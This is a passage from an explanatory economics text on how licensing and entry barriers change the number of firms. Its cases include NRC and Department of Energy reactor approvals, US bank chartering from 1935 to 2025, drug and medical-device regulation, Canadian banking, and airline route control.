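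The usual result was a licence with conditions. A large utility might have to sell small neighbouring utilities a share of the plant, or carry electricity for them over its power lines. Alabama Power, for example, had to offer a rural electric cooperative part of its Farley plant, and a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in 1982. These conditions could raise the number of owners and help small utilities survive, but they did not increase the number of reactor vendors, since the applicants were utilities.

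Congress ended the NRC's review for new applications in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. By then other federal bodies supervised competition in electricity, including access to power lines, and critics thought the NRC was duplicating their work. The section is still an unusual precedent because it used an entry licence to protect small firms from large ones.

### The new applicants of the 2020s

Dozens of companies now hope to sell small or advanced reactors in the United States, but far fewer have permission to build one, and fewer still have a working reactor. The companies that sell reactors are a different group from each of these. The applicant for a licence is often the customer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, applied in 2025 to build a small reactor designed by General Electric and Hitachi, and a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow applied to build four from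 X-energy, a new vendor. TerraPower, another new vendor, applied in 2024 through its own subsidiary for a plant in Wyoming.

By the end of 2024, the NRC had issued construction permits to Kairos Power, a California company, and Abilene Christian University in Texas. Kairos received one in 2023 for a test reactor and another in 2024 for a two-reactor demonstration plant, both in Tennessee. The university's permit was for a research reactor. A construction permit allows its holder to build a reactor, but the holder needs a further licence to operate it.

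A second route opened in 2025. The Department of Energy can authorise certain test reactors itself, and an executive order in May told it to aim for at least three advanced reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026. Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025.

Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reactor in Idaho was the first in the Department of Energy's programme to reach criticality, in early June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme*, 2026). Valar Atomics followed later that month (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Aalo Atomics had become the fourth on the day of the deadline. By 6 August, Oklo's test reactor in Texas had also reached criticality, and Deep Fission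 had received approval for the safety design of its underground reactor, which had not yet reached criticality (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026).

At least five pilot reactors had reached criticality within about two months of the first. This suggests that the earlier process for getting permission had been holding companies back. Antares was founded only in 2023 and had raised just over $140 million, less than a third of what NuScale spent preparing its application. Its Mark-0 was the first new type of reactor to reach criticality at the Idaho laboratory in more than 50 years. But the government also allocated fuel to Antares and let it use a government laboratory, so the change in the permission process was not the only thing that helped it.

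These reactors are also a long way from commercial plants. The Mark-0 ran at essentially zero power and generated no electricity, according to the laboratory's director, quoted in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026). Antares plans its first deployments, for military and space customers, in 2028. Most of the companies in the demonstration programme of the 1950s and 1960s never sold a commercial reactor, even though the programme produced plants that fed electricity into the grid.

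Congress and the President have tried to make NRC licensing faster and cheaper. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered the agency's hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants and relaxed the ban on foreign ownership for companies from certain friendly countries. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 called for the NRC to decide each new reactor application within 18 months.

In October 2026 the NRC finished its first major change to reactor regulations under that order. Companies applying for a commercial licence may now rely on test data and analyses from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor. The NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department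 of Energy* describes this as an additional way to demonstrate a design's safety functions. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A much larger, 553-page overhaul was at the proposal stage in July, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

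The October rule should lower the cost of entry, but mainly for companies that already have a government-authorised reactor. A start-up outside the pilot programme will have less evidence to offer and may wait longer, much as unfamiliar firms do in Carpenter's model of drug approval. The rule could therefore bring in several new vendors quickly and then give them an advantage over later entrants.

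## Before-and-after estimates of bank entry rules

Counting banks, drug companies or reactor vendors cannot show how many there would have been without a licence. One way to estimate that number is to find a date when the rules changed and compare entry before and after it. The economy and other influences on entry will have changed too, so the researcher has to subtract their effect:

*effect of the rule = (entry after − entry before) − change due to everything else*

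The part in brackets is easy to measure if good records exist. The last term is hard, because nobody can observe it directly.

Before-and-after comparison suits banking better than drugs or reactors, because yearly figures for new banks go back about a century and the entry rules changed more than once. The rules became stricter in 1935, officials relaxed them in the early 1960s, and many people think they became stricter again after 2008.

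### The Banking Act of 1935

Peltzman's *Entry in commercial banking* (1965) compared the rate at which banks opened before the Banking Act of 1935 with the rate from 1936 to 1962. His data began in 1921, when the states and the Comptroller of the Currency were still competing for applicants. Peltzman concluded that the Act's federal review of new banks cut entry by at least half from what it would otherwise have been. Stigler cited this work when he wrote that the FDIC had reduced entry into banking by 60%.

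Peltzman adjusted for bank profits, since people open more banks when banking pays well. But a rule that keeps new banks out also raises the profits of existing ones, so profits after 1935 were partly a result of the rule he was studying. Suppose 20 banks open each year for every 1,000 existing banks when the return on capital is 10%, and each additional percentage point attracts two more. A new law cuts openings to eight, and the reduced competition raises the return to 12%. A researcher who adjusts for profits would expect 24 openings at that return and conclude that the law prevented 16 of them, or 67%. Without the law, however, the return would have stayed at 10% and 20 banks would have opened, so the law prevented 12 openings, or 60%.

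Edwards and Edwards (1974), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Regulation*, reanalysed Peltzman's data with this problem in mind. They found that the charter rules had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than he had estimated. Their own figures are also open to some doubt, because they did not estimate both quantities at once, which is the standard statistical method when two quantities influence each other.

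A cruder approach ignores profits and compares average entry rates. In Federal Reserve data, the number of banks opening each year averaged about 1.7% of existing banks in 1921–35 and 0.7% in 1936–62, a fall of 59%, which is slightly more than Peltzman's minimum. The first average excludes 1933 and 1934, when a very large number of closed banks reopened, but it counts reopenings in the other years as entry. The rate for new banks alone before 1935 was therefore probably below 1.7%.

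The bigger difficulty is that much else changed in the 1930s. *Federal Reserve Structure, Economic Ideas, and Banking Policy During the “Quiet Period”* (Bordo and Prescott, 2024) describes how, in the same few years, Congress created deposit insurance, banned interest on checking accounts, let regulators cap interest on savings and separated commercial from investment banking. Some of these changes should have encouraged entry. Insurance made depositors more willing to trust a new bank, and limits on interest tend to attract newcomers if they can get charters. If these reforms did encourage entry, the charter rules must have reduced it by more than the raw figures suggest.

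Other changes would have lowered entry regardless of the charter rules. Thousands of banks failed in the 1920s, and a town whose only bank had just failed was an obvious place to open another. Deposit insurance later made failures rare, so fewer towns needed a replacement bank. Short-term interest rates were also close to zero for much of the late 1930s and early 1940s, which made banking less profitable for newcomers. These changes could account for a good part of the fall in entry, but comparing average entry before and after the Act treats the whole fall as an effect of the Act.

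### From fewer new banks to fewer banks

An entry rate of 0.7% instead of 1.7% sounds like a small difference, but it lasted for 27 years. Let e be the entry rate and x the share of banks that fail or merge each year. If both stay constant, the number of banks after T years is

*N(T) = N(0) × (1 + e − x)^T*

The United States had about 14,000 banks throughout this period, so the departure rate must have roughly matched the entry rate of 0.7%. If entry had continued at 1.7% and the departure rate had stayed the same, the number of banks would have grown by 1% a year, reaching about 18,300 after 27 years. The actual number was about a quarter lower than that.

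This difference is probably too large, because some of the extra banks would have failed or driven out weak incumbents. If extra exits had offset half of the extra entry, there would have been about 16,000 banks, and the shortfall would be 13%. Entry would also have slowed as towns filled up with banks. In the 1920s the number of banks fell steeply even though new ones were opening at the higher rate.

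The opposite error is also possible, because the years 1921–35 included a long farm slump and the worst of the Great Depression. They may be a poor guide to how many people would have opened banks in the prosperous 1950s. With unrestricted entry, the rate might have been well above 1.7%.

### James Saxon's charters

In November 1961 James Saxon became Comptroller of the Currency and began to admit new national banks more readily than his immediate predecessors had. His office granted 513 charters for new banks between 1962 and 1965, according to the OCC. That is about 128 a year, or nearly 1% of the country's commercial banks. Over the previous 25 years, new national and state banks together had averaged 0.7% a year. Some of Saxon's applicants would probably have obtained state charters if he had refused them, so not all 513 were additional banks.

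Saxon set out his reasons in a policy statement reprinted in the OCC's *Studies in Banking Competition and the Banking Structure* (1966). He thought that strict chartering had caused "artificial shortages" of banks as people and industry moved to new places after the war. He accepted that the government had to control entry to keep the banking system sound, but denied that existing banks had any right to protection from competitors. He pointed out that the only way to rule out failures caused by new entry would be to ban it. He also observed that charters were valuable because they were in limited supply, as one would expect if chartering had been working like a quota.

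Many of the new banks were in small towns. Storrs (2019), in *This will drive them wild…wild*, credits Saxon with breaking up "Rotary Club cartels", presumably local bankers who knew one another socially and did not compete very hard. Even one new bank could make a big difference to customers in such a town, though it would hardly affect the national total.

Saxon's term is in some ways a better test than the 1935 Act. The needs test, deposit insurance and the limits on interest all remained in place. The main change was in how Saxon used his discretion, and entry rose quickly after he took office. This makes it more likely that strict chartering had been holding entry down.

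By 1966, Saxon's last year, the entry rate had fallen back to where it was before he arrived. He may have caused some of the decline, since he had temporarily stopped chartering banks in some markets he thought were nearly saturated. Entry rose sharply from 1968, under his successors, and was cyclical after that. The average entry rate for 1962–83 was about the same as for 1921–35. Another reading of the data is that entry had been rising gradually since about 1950 and Saxon accelerated the rise.

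Entry was still restricted after 1962, even though the entry rate had returned to its earlier level. In the 1970s, the Comptroller was still turning down about two in five applications for national banks. A growing economy with a fairly strict rule can produce as many new banks as a depressed economy with a lenient one.

These entry rates also leave out branches. The number of bank and savings association offices was roughly constant from 1934 to the early 1950s and then almost tripled by the early 1980s. Local competition therefore probably increased more than the number of new banks suggests.

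Economists disagree about why control of entry worked for as long as it did. Rivalry between the states and the Comptroller had undermined it around 1900, and rivalry could have done so again after 1935, because three federal agencies still shared the power to admit insured banks. Butler and Macey (1988), in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*, argue that rivalry between the agencies was mostly an illusion, because state-chartered banks still depended on federal deposit insurance. They add that when state and federal regulators did compete, they competed to restrict entry. The low entry rate from 1936 to 1962 fits their argument, but Saxon's 513 charters do not, because a single agency could still let in many new banks if its head wanted to.

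### The collapse after 2008

From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 new banks opened each year. Only four opened from 2010 to 2015. Many people blamed the regulations that followed the financial crisis. In 2009, the FDIC extended the time new banks must follow their approved business plans from three years to seven. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform law, in July 2010.

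The direct cost of applying was not the obstacle. *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) gives a median state filing fee of $3,000 and a median capital requirement of $1.5 million. New York indicated that a successful bank in the New York City area might need more than $30 million. Unlike a fee, capital stays with the bank, which can lend it.

Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to separate the effect of the new regulations from that of the weak economy. They collected data on about 3,100 counties for each year from 1976. In their model, a bank opens in a county if it expects to make a profit there, which depends on the county's population and income, the national interest rate, the rules in force and chance. A second version, starting in 1999, adds local unemployment and how reliably residents repay their debts. Both versions also include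 a "shift" that begins in 2010 and captures anything not covered by the other variables that discouraged new banks from then on.

The economists then changed one thing at a time. They chose 2006, when 145 banks opened, as the last normal year. The table gives the number of new banks each version predicts per year.

| Conditions in the model | Version from 1999 | Version from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 economy, no shift | 136 | 143 |
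| 2013 economy, no shift | 34 | 35 |
| 2006 economy, with the shift | 9 | 7 |

Low interest rates and the weak economy would therefore have eliminated about 75% of new banks even if the rules had not changed. The shift alone would have eliminated about 94%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause alone would have deterred many of the same people. If the first cause removes 75% of 136 new banks, 34 remain, and if the second removes 94% of those, about two are left.

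Near-zero interest rates, greater fear of risk and the new rules all arrived within about two years. The shift could reflect any of them, so the 94% is not an estimate of the effect of regulation. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone might have prevented almost all of the new banks or none of them.

There is some separate evidence that low interest rates matter. A new bank has no older loans still earning higher rates, and it keeps about 22% of its assets in short-term lending to other banks, compared with 4% at small established banks. Its income therefore falls quickly when interest rates do. Established banks also stopped expanding into new areas at about the same time, although the FDIC's longer supervision of new banks did not apply to them. Other new rules did apply to them, so this evidence does not rule out regulation in general as a cause.

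The 75% estimate is less certain than the model's sample of more than 100,000 observations might suggest. Every county faces the same national interest rate in a given year, so the rate's effect has to be estimated from fewer than forty years of data. Before the crisis, the rate had never been below 1.1%. Adams and Gramlich had to assume how lower rates would affect the number of new banks, and in their main models a fall from 1% to 0.1% deters as many new banks as a fall from 10% to 1%. In most of their alternative models, the economy and interest rates explain between 61% and 86% of the decline. The share is lower in versions that assume a smaller effect at very low rates, which they included as a lower bound.

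New banks remained rare even after the economy had recovered and the main short-term interest rate had risen above 5% in 2023, about its 2006 level. Banking Dive (2025) reported that the OCC had received 14 charter applications so far in 2025, about as many as from 2021 to 2024 combined. The earlier period therefore averaged about four a year. State charters would add to the total, but the pace still looks much more like the last row of the table than the first. This is a rough test, but dozens of new banks should have opened if low rates and weak demand had been the only obstacles. Whatever caused the shift has outlasted the low interest rates.

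Regulation may be one reason few people start small banks. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller in 2025, blamed earlier officials for dissuading applicants and described the rise in applications as a return to normal. He was hardly a neutral judge of his predecessors, and much of the rise came from companies seeking trust charters, which do not let them take deposits or make ordinary loans. Banking Dive later reported 18 applications in 2025, of which only Erebor's had led to an open bank by the time of the report. Competition from online lenders and the cost of modern banking technology may also discourage people from starting small banks, and a model with a single shift in 2010 cannot separate the effects of these causes.

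Adams and Gramlich cite McCord and Prescott's finding that the lack of new banks was the main reason the number of American banks fell after the 2008 crisis. Before then, new banks had replaced many of those lost to mergers.

The estimate for 1935 is more convincing than any for the years after 2008, because entry recovered when officials relaxed the rules in the 1960s. But it measures the effect of a stricter licence compared with a looser one, because banks generally needed a charter before 1935 and still needed one throughout Saxon's term. None of these comparisons includes a period in which anyone could open a bank without permission, so they cannot show how many banks there would have been without licensing.

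## Studies with a comparison group

A before-and-after estimate depends on something nobody can observe, the change that would have happened without the new rule. A comparison group is a set of places, firms or products that the rule did not reach. The change there serves as an estimate of the missing number:

*effect of the rule = (change where the rule applied) − (change where it did not)*

Suppose two states each have 1,000 banks, and 20 new banks open in each state every year. One state makes charters harder to get just as a farm slump hits both. Entry falls to eight banks a year in that state and to 14 in the other. A before-and-after study of the first state would attribute the whole fall of 12 to the law. Using the second state as a comparison attributes six to the law and six to the slump.

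This comparison works only if entry in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. The law must also not affect entry in the comparison state. If some rejected organisers opened banks there instead, entry in that state might be 16 instead of 14. The estimated effect would then rise to eight new banks a year, although the law had reduced entry across the two states by only four.

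### Towns on either side of 6,000 people

The federal banking law of the 1860s required a new national bank to have at least $50,000 in capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in a town of up to 50,000, and $200,000 anywhere larger. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) used the 6,000-person line to create a comparison group. A town of 5,900 people is much like a town of 6,100, but founders had to raise twice as much money to open a national bank in the larger one.

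Two details of the law made the comparison more reliable. The law took a town's population from the latest census, so the capital requirement normally changed only once a decade. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 people in 1870 and 7,094 in 1880, so the minimum capital for a new national bank there doubled when the 1880 results came out. Existing banks did not have to add capital when their town crossed the population threshold, so a change in their own requirement could not explain any change in their behavior.

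Carlson and his co-authors took towns that had a national bank and had been below 6,000 in the previous census. They compared the towns that crossed the line in the next census with those that stayed below it. The censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890 gave them 2,864 observations of about 1,700 towns, of which 285 crossed the line. For each town they counted the national banks that opened over the following decade, and fitted the equation

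*entrants = a + b × above + c × (population − 6,000) + d × above × (population − 6,000)*

Here "above" is 1 for towns over the line and 0 for others. The terms with c and d allow larger towns to attract more banks, at a different rate on each side of the line. The coefficient b then measures the jump at 6,000, which the gradual effect of population cannot explain. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

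About 0.35 national banks per town opened over the decade in towns just below the line, compared with about 0.1 in towns just above it. The estimates imply that the higher requirement kept out between 0.25 and 0.3 national banks per town, or roughly one for every four towns. *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023), which rechecked the version published in 2022, gives that version's range as 0.21 to 0.27.

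The capital rule probably caused the drop. More than two-thirds of new national banks opened with exactly the minimum capital, so the rule was evidently a constraint. Towns just above and just below the population cutoff had similar numbers of banks, railway connections and factories beforehand. When Carlson and colleagues tested other cutoffs between 4,000 and 8,000 people, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant. They also found no sign that anyone had manipulated census counts to push towns over the cutoff.

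Nearly all these towns started with only one or two national banks, so a difference of a quarter of a bank is proportionally large. If no bank closed, towns that started with one would average 1.35 banks after ten years below the line and 1.10 above it, or 19% fewer. For towns that started with two, the shortfall would be 11%. The simple formula for the number of firms predicts a long-run fall of about 30% when the cost of entry doubles. The effect here should be smaller because a decade is short and the founders did not lose the capital they put in.

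The effect on the total number of banks depends on how many of the deterred founders opened state banks instead, which usually needed less capital. In an earlier version of the study, based only on the 1880 census, Carlson and colleagues found that in towns with one national bank, crossing the line cut the chance of a second national bank by about 35%. State banks made up part of the difference, leaving about 0.2 fewer banks of any kind. The later version, which used three censuses, found no significant increase in state banks.

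Other founders may have opened banks in nearby towns instead. The average town in the sample was about 10 kilometres from another town with a bank, which was far for customers in the 1880s but not for a founder choosing where to open a bank. A founder who gave up on a town of 6,100 could open a bank with $50,000 in capital in a smaller town nearby. If this happened often, the higher requirement moved banks around more than it reduced their number nationally, and the study overstates the national effect.

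The rule also changed how existing banks behaved. Over the decade, their lending grew by 13 to 15 percentage points less in towns above the line, compared with average growth of 27 points. The difference was at least as large when the comparison was limited to towns where no new bank opened. Existing banks below the line seem to have lent more to discourage newcomers, so the threat of entry affected customers even where nobody entered, an effect that a count of firms would not show.

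But existing banks above the line were about 5 percentage points less likely to fail during the decade, a large difference given an average failure rate of only 4%. In the published version, the gap is about 8 points. Banks facing less threat of new competitors held more capital relative to their loans and probably chose safer borrowers.

Fewer failures also leave more banks open. If the failure rate were 5 percentage points lower, a town with two incumbents would keep 0.1 more banks on average, which would offset more than a third of the missing entrants. A study that measured only entry would therefore overstate the capital rule's effect on the number of banks.

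The results on lending are less secure than those on entry. Calef and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the published study's results and found most of them robust. But when they dropped the top and bottom 1% of values, the estimates for lending growth generally stopped being statistically significant. Some findings also changed with the range of town sizes in the sample. The study covers only small towns where one more bank would have made a big difference, so it cannot show what a higher capital requirement would do in a city with fifty banks.

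### States with different banking laws

American states wrote many of their own banking laws, so researchers can compare states with different rules. In *Government Policy and Banking Market Structure in the 1920s*, Wheelock (1993) found that states with deposit insurance, low minimum capital requirements and limits on branches had the most banks per person. Each of these policies helps small banks to open or survive.

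The same study shows that some of the policies that had raised the number of banks did not keep it high for long. During the 1920s, consolidation was greatest in states where falling incomes caused many failures, where deposits were insured or where branching increased. Insured state banks failed so often that state banks declined relative to national banks, particularly in the states with deposit insurance.

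Comparing states at one moment is weaker evidence than comparing towns just above and below a population cutoff, because states choose their laws. A farming state with hundreds of small, scattered towns would probably have many small banks under any rules. Those banks would then lobby for branching limits and low capital requirements, so the number of banks could be partly a cause of the laws.

*Free Banking and Bank Entry in Nineteenth-Century New York* (Bodenhorn 2004) compares states over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between them. New York's free banking law of 1838 replaced special acts of the legislature with a standards test. Massachusetts had granted charters generously since the 1820s, so its 1851 free banking law made little difference. Pennsylvania continued to grant few charters until 1860. Bodenhorn counted new banks by county in 1830–37 and 1850–57,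 both periods of growth that ended in a financial panic, and adjusted for population and other signs of demand.

The table shows how many new banks a New York or Pennsylvania county had for each new bank in a similar Massachusetts county. The ranges come from three versions of the calculation.

| | 1830–37 | 1850–57 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.17 to 0.28 | 1.23 to 1.50 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.16 to 0.21 |

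After New York's 1838 law, its rate of bank formation relative to Massachusetts rose five- to sevenfold. Pennsylvania's rose by a third to two-thirds, although its policy had hardly changed. If New York's rate would have risen as much as Pennsylvania's without the law, the law multiplied the number of new banks by roughly four or five. The true effect may be larger, because New York had already relaxed its chartering in 1829, when it introduced an insurance fund for bank creditors, so the 1830s were not its strictest years.

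More banks did not bring a matching increase in banking capital. In the 1850s, capital per head grew by about $6 less in a New York county than in a similar Massachusetts one. New York's banks were larger on average than those in Massachusetts, so the new banks were not unusually small. Bodenhorn thinks the requirement to back banknotes with government bonds made the business less profitable. In 1849, free banks outside New York City and Albany lent $1.18 for every dollar of capital, while older banks that still had charters from the legislature lent $1.80.

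This difference helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about free banking. Kenneth Ng found that bank assets in states that adopted free banking grew no faster than regional or national trends. But a law can remove a barrier to starting a firm and still impose a cost on running one. Measured only by capital or assets, New York's reform would seem to have failed to open the industry, yet it had a very large effect on the number of new banks.

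The repeal of branching limits gives a third set of state comparisons. In 1975, only 14 states allowed banks to open branches anywhere in the state, and 12 banned branches altogether. By 1990 all but a few had statewide branching, but they had got there at different times: New York in 1976, Ohio in 1979, Pennsylvania in 1982 and Texas in 1988, for example. A state that had not yet changed its law could serve as a comparison for one that had. Jayaratne and Strahan (1997), in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, used the equation

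*outcome = usual level in the state + national effect of the year + g × branching allowed*

The first term absorbs permanent differences between states, and the second absorbs events that affected every state in the same year, such as a national recession. With both removed, g measures the change that followed repeal. Statewide branching halved loan losses from 1.2% to 0.6% of loans a year and lowered the average interest rate on loans from 11.5% to 11.1%.

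Jayaratne and Strahan did not estimate how repealing branching limits affected the number of banks, but they explain why the number would fall. Their second study, *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* (1998), found that better banks grew at the expense of less efficient rivals after repeal. They also cite research showing that some small banks left the industry and that holding companies turned their separate banks into branches. Branching limits had therefore kept the number of banks high partly by protecting weak ones.

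The method worked less well for laws that let banks from other states enter. Most states passed these between 1985 and 1988, so few states were left to compare them with. Loan losses fell after these laws too, but the result disappeared once Jayaratne and Strahan adjusted for local economic conditions. Even the branching laws were not passed at random times. Some states may have changed their laws because their banks were in trouble, in which case part of the later improvement was an ordinary recovery.

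### Did the 1962 law reduce the number of new drugs?

After Congress began to require proof of efficacy in 1962, the number of new chemical entities fell by about two-thirds, and the number of firms introducing them fell by more than half. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman used figures on demand from 1948 to 1962, such as the number of prescriptions, to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law. They introduced far fewer, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

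The FDA first answered that the decline was illusory because companies had merely stopped introducing unimportant drugs. Peltzman had tested a related idea, that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs. Ratings from hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962, so the loss of ineffective drugs could not explain much of the fall.

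Other objections were harder to answer. Alexander Schmidt, then the head of the FDA, argued that researchers had already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and that new drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Toxicology was also improving, so careful companies would have done more safety tests anyway. Peltzman's method could not separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the law, since each would make the actual number of new drugs lower than he predicted.

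Martin Baily, another economist, had tried to separate the two causes a year earlier. He assumed that discoveries become harder as the number of recent new drugs rises, and estimated this effect alongside that of the law. With data to 1969, both mattered, and the law appeared to have multiplied the cost of a new drug by 3.8. But Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas added five more years of data in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, and the effect of used-up opportunities vanished. Under Baily's formula, the law would then have appeared to raise the cost nearly tenfold. Because the results changed so much with five more years of data, they are not a reliable guide to the effect of either cause.

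Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had harmed children there too, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The economists measured how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research, using spending from about five years before each drug's launch to allow for development time.

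| New drugs per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, the number had fallen almost sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. Research had therefore become less productive even without the American law, so Schmidt was partly right. Dividing the American fall by the British one leaves a factor of about 2.1 that was specific to the United States. The last row also fits the idea that regulation mattered, since Britain's figure fell by 58% after it began to require proof of efficacy, while the American figure fell by only 26%.

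A fuller calculation gave a similar result. In Britain, new drugs per dollar of research fell by about 15% a year during the 1960s. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that the American figure would have fallen at the same rate without the 1962 law, and attributed only the additional fall to regulation. On that assumption, the law multiplied the average cost of a new chemical entity by 2.3. They also tried replacing the before-and-after split with the FDA's average approval time, which rose from seven months to 27, and got a factor of 1.86.

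These estimates of the American law's effect are probably too low in some respects, because the economists treated the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and American rules may also have raised British companies' costs, since those companies wanted to sell drugs to Americans.

The estimates could also be too high, because the American figures rely on Paul de Haen's lists, which may include too many early drugs. If only the American figure for 1960–61 were cut by 37%, in line with the FDA's later correction, the American fall would be less than fourfold, and the factor would shrink from 2.1 to about 1.3. The lists for later years and for Britain may contain similar errors, and correcting those would raise the factor again. The study also has only two years of British data from before the American law changed.

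A doubling of costs would explain only a small part of the total increase. One industry estimate put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972, nearly ten times as much. If regulation multiplied the cost by 2.3, inflation, harder science and other causes must together have multiplied it by about four. In the simple formula for the number of firms, a 2.3-fold increase in cost would leave room for six rival drugs instead of ten.

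In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of the three economists, examined which firms lost most, again using British companies as a comparison. He found that the smaller American companies suffered devastating losses in research productivity, while the largest suffered moderate ones. The largest companies apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to offset the extra cost of research.

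Thomas's result matters for the number of firms because it separates the effect of the law from the worldwide decline in new drugs. If small companies had run out of ideas sooner than large ones, small British companies should have suffered in the same way. The result also fits the widening lead of the biggest American sellers in new drugs after 1966. But each small company introduces few drugs, so a handful of successes or failures can change the average for small companies considerably. The result is not evidence of regulatory capture, for the reasons Carpenter gives.

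### Easier approval for some medical devices

Medical devices allow a comparison within one country. The FDA sorts them into three classes. A company usually needs clinical evidence to sell a new class III device, such as a replacement heart valve. For a class II device, it usually only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most class I devices need no review before sale. The FDA occasionally moves a type of device to a lower class, which makes entry cheaper for that type and leaves the rules for other types unchanged.

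In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared device types that moved down with similar types that did not. After a move, more firms entered and companies developed more new technologies, especially small and inexperienced firms. The prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell. Thomas had found roughly the same pattern in the other direction, with costlier approval hurting small firms most.

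Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths and serious injuries from defective devices. For some types of device, reports of harm fell significantly. Rogers suggests that the companies took more care because they were more exposed to lawsuits. Federal approval of a class III device protects its maker from many claims under state law, and the maker loses much of this protection when the device moves to class II.

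The FDA lowers the class of a device when it thinks lighter rules will be enough to keep patients safe, often after years of experience with the product. The lighter rules may therefore have done little harm because the agency chose the devices well, in which case the result does not show that it could relax the rules for every device. This problem affects the results on entry less, although the agency might also favour types of device that already interest many companies. Some of the new entrants may have moved from other kinds of device, so the total number of device companies probably rose by less than the comparison suggests.

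### Canada and the United States

The contrast in the number of banks is greatest with Canada. Until 1980, Parliament had to pass a special act for each new bank, and from 1871 the founders generally needed $500,000 of subscribed capital, ten times the minimum for a national bank in a small American town. But once chartered, a Canadian bank could open branches across the country.

Canada had about 50 banks in the mid-1870s and ten by the early 1930s, with thousands of branches between them. The United States had more than 14,000 commercial banks in 1934. Its population was about twelve times Canada's, so with as many banks per person as Canada it would have had about 120. Mergers before the 1930s caused most of the Canadian decline. The Depression did not cause it, since no Canadian bank failed in the 1930s.

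Two differences between the countries could explain this gap, and both would tend to give Canada fewer banks. Canada made charters expensive and let banks branch, while the American states mostly made charters cheap and restricted branches. Wheelock's comparison of American states suggests that both policies mattered, but comparing only two countries cannot show how much each policy contributed. Like the comparison of reactor suppliers abroad, this one includes no country without licensing.

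The two policies also affect each other. In a country with nationwide branching, a new bank in a small town must compete with branches of large banks, so fewer people would apply for a charter there even if charters were free. Canada's strict charter rules may therefore have kept out relatively few founders, at least once the large branch networks existed.

The United States has since removed most of its branching limits, but it still has far more banks for its population than Canada. It had 3,815 commercial banks at the end of 2025. Canada has about three dozen domestic banks and roughly an eighth of the population, so the same ratio would give the United States around 300. Very few new American banks have opened since 2008, so easy entry today cannot explain the difference. Most of the remaining American banks received their charters decades ago, when the law protected them from branches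 of larger banks, and many have survived the loss of that protection.

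## Who pushed for tighter or looser barriers

A rule can protect the firms already in a market even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. Stigler expected industries to ask for control of entry and regulators to run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Lobbying and votes are a more direct test of Stigler's idea than the number of firms, because they show who wanted a barrier and who opposed it.

### Closed skies, 1938 to 1978

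In the early 1930s many small American airlines depended on government contracts to carry mail. Officials and airline executives complained of "destructive competition", and in 1938 Congress created what became the Civil Aeronautics Board. For forty years the Board controlled entry, fares, subsidies and mergers. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes this regulation as a protective system that the industry had succeeded in establishing.

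The Civil Aeronautics Board let existing airlines keep the routes they already flew, but newcomers faced a needs test. Sixteen of the original airlines were trunk carriers, which flew the main routes between states. By the late 1970s, mergers had reduced them to eleven, and the Board had not admitted any new ones, although passenger traffic had grown by about 15% a year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted 79 applications for trunk certificates since 1950, none of them successful. The Comptroller of the Currency also used a needs test, but approved more than half of the applications for national banks in the 1970s.

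Counting every airline makes the main routes look more open than they were. The Heritage Foundation found 298 airlines in the country and 86 entrants since 1938, but most were small. The Board had admitted "local service" carriers to connect smaller communities, and in 1978 they still accounted for less than 10% of domestic traffic.

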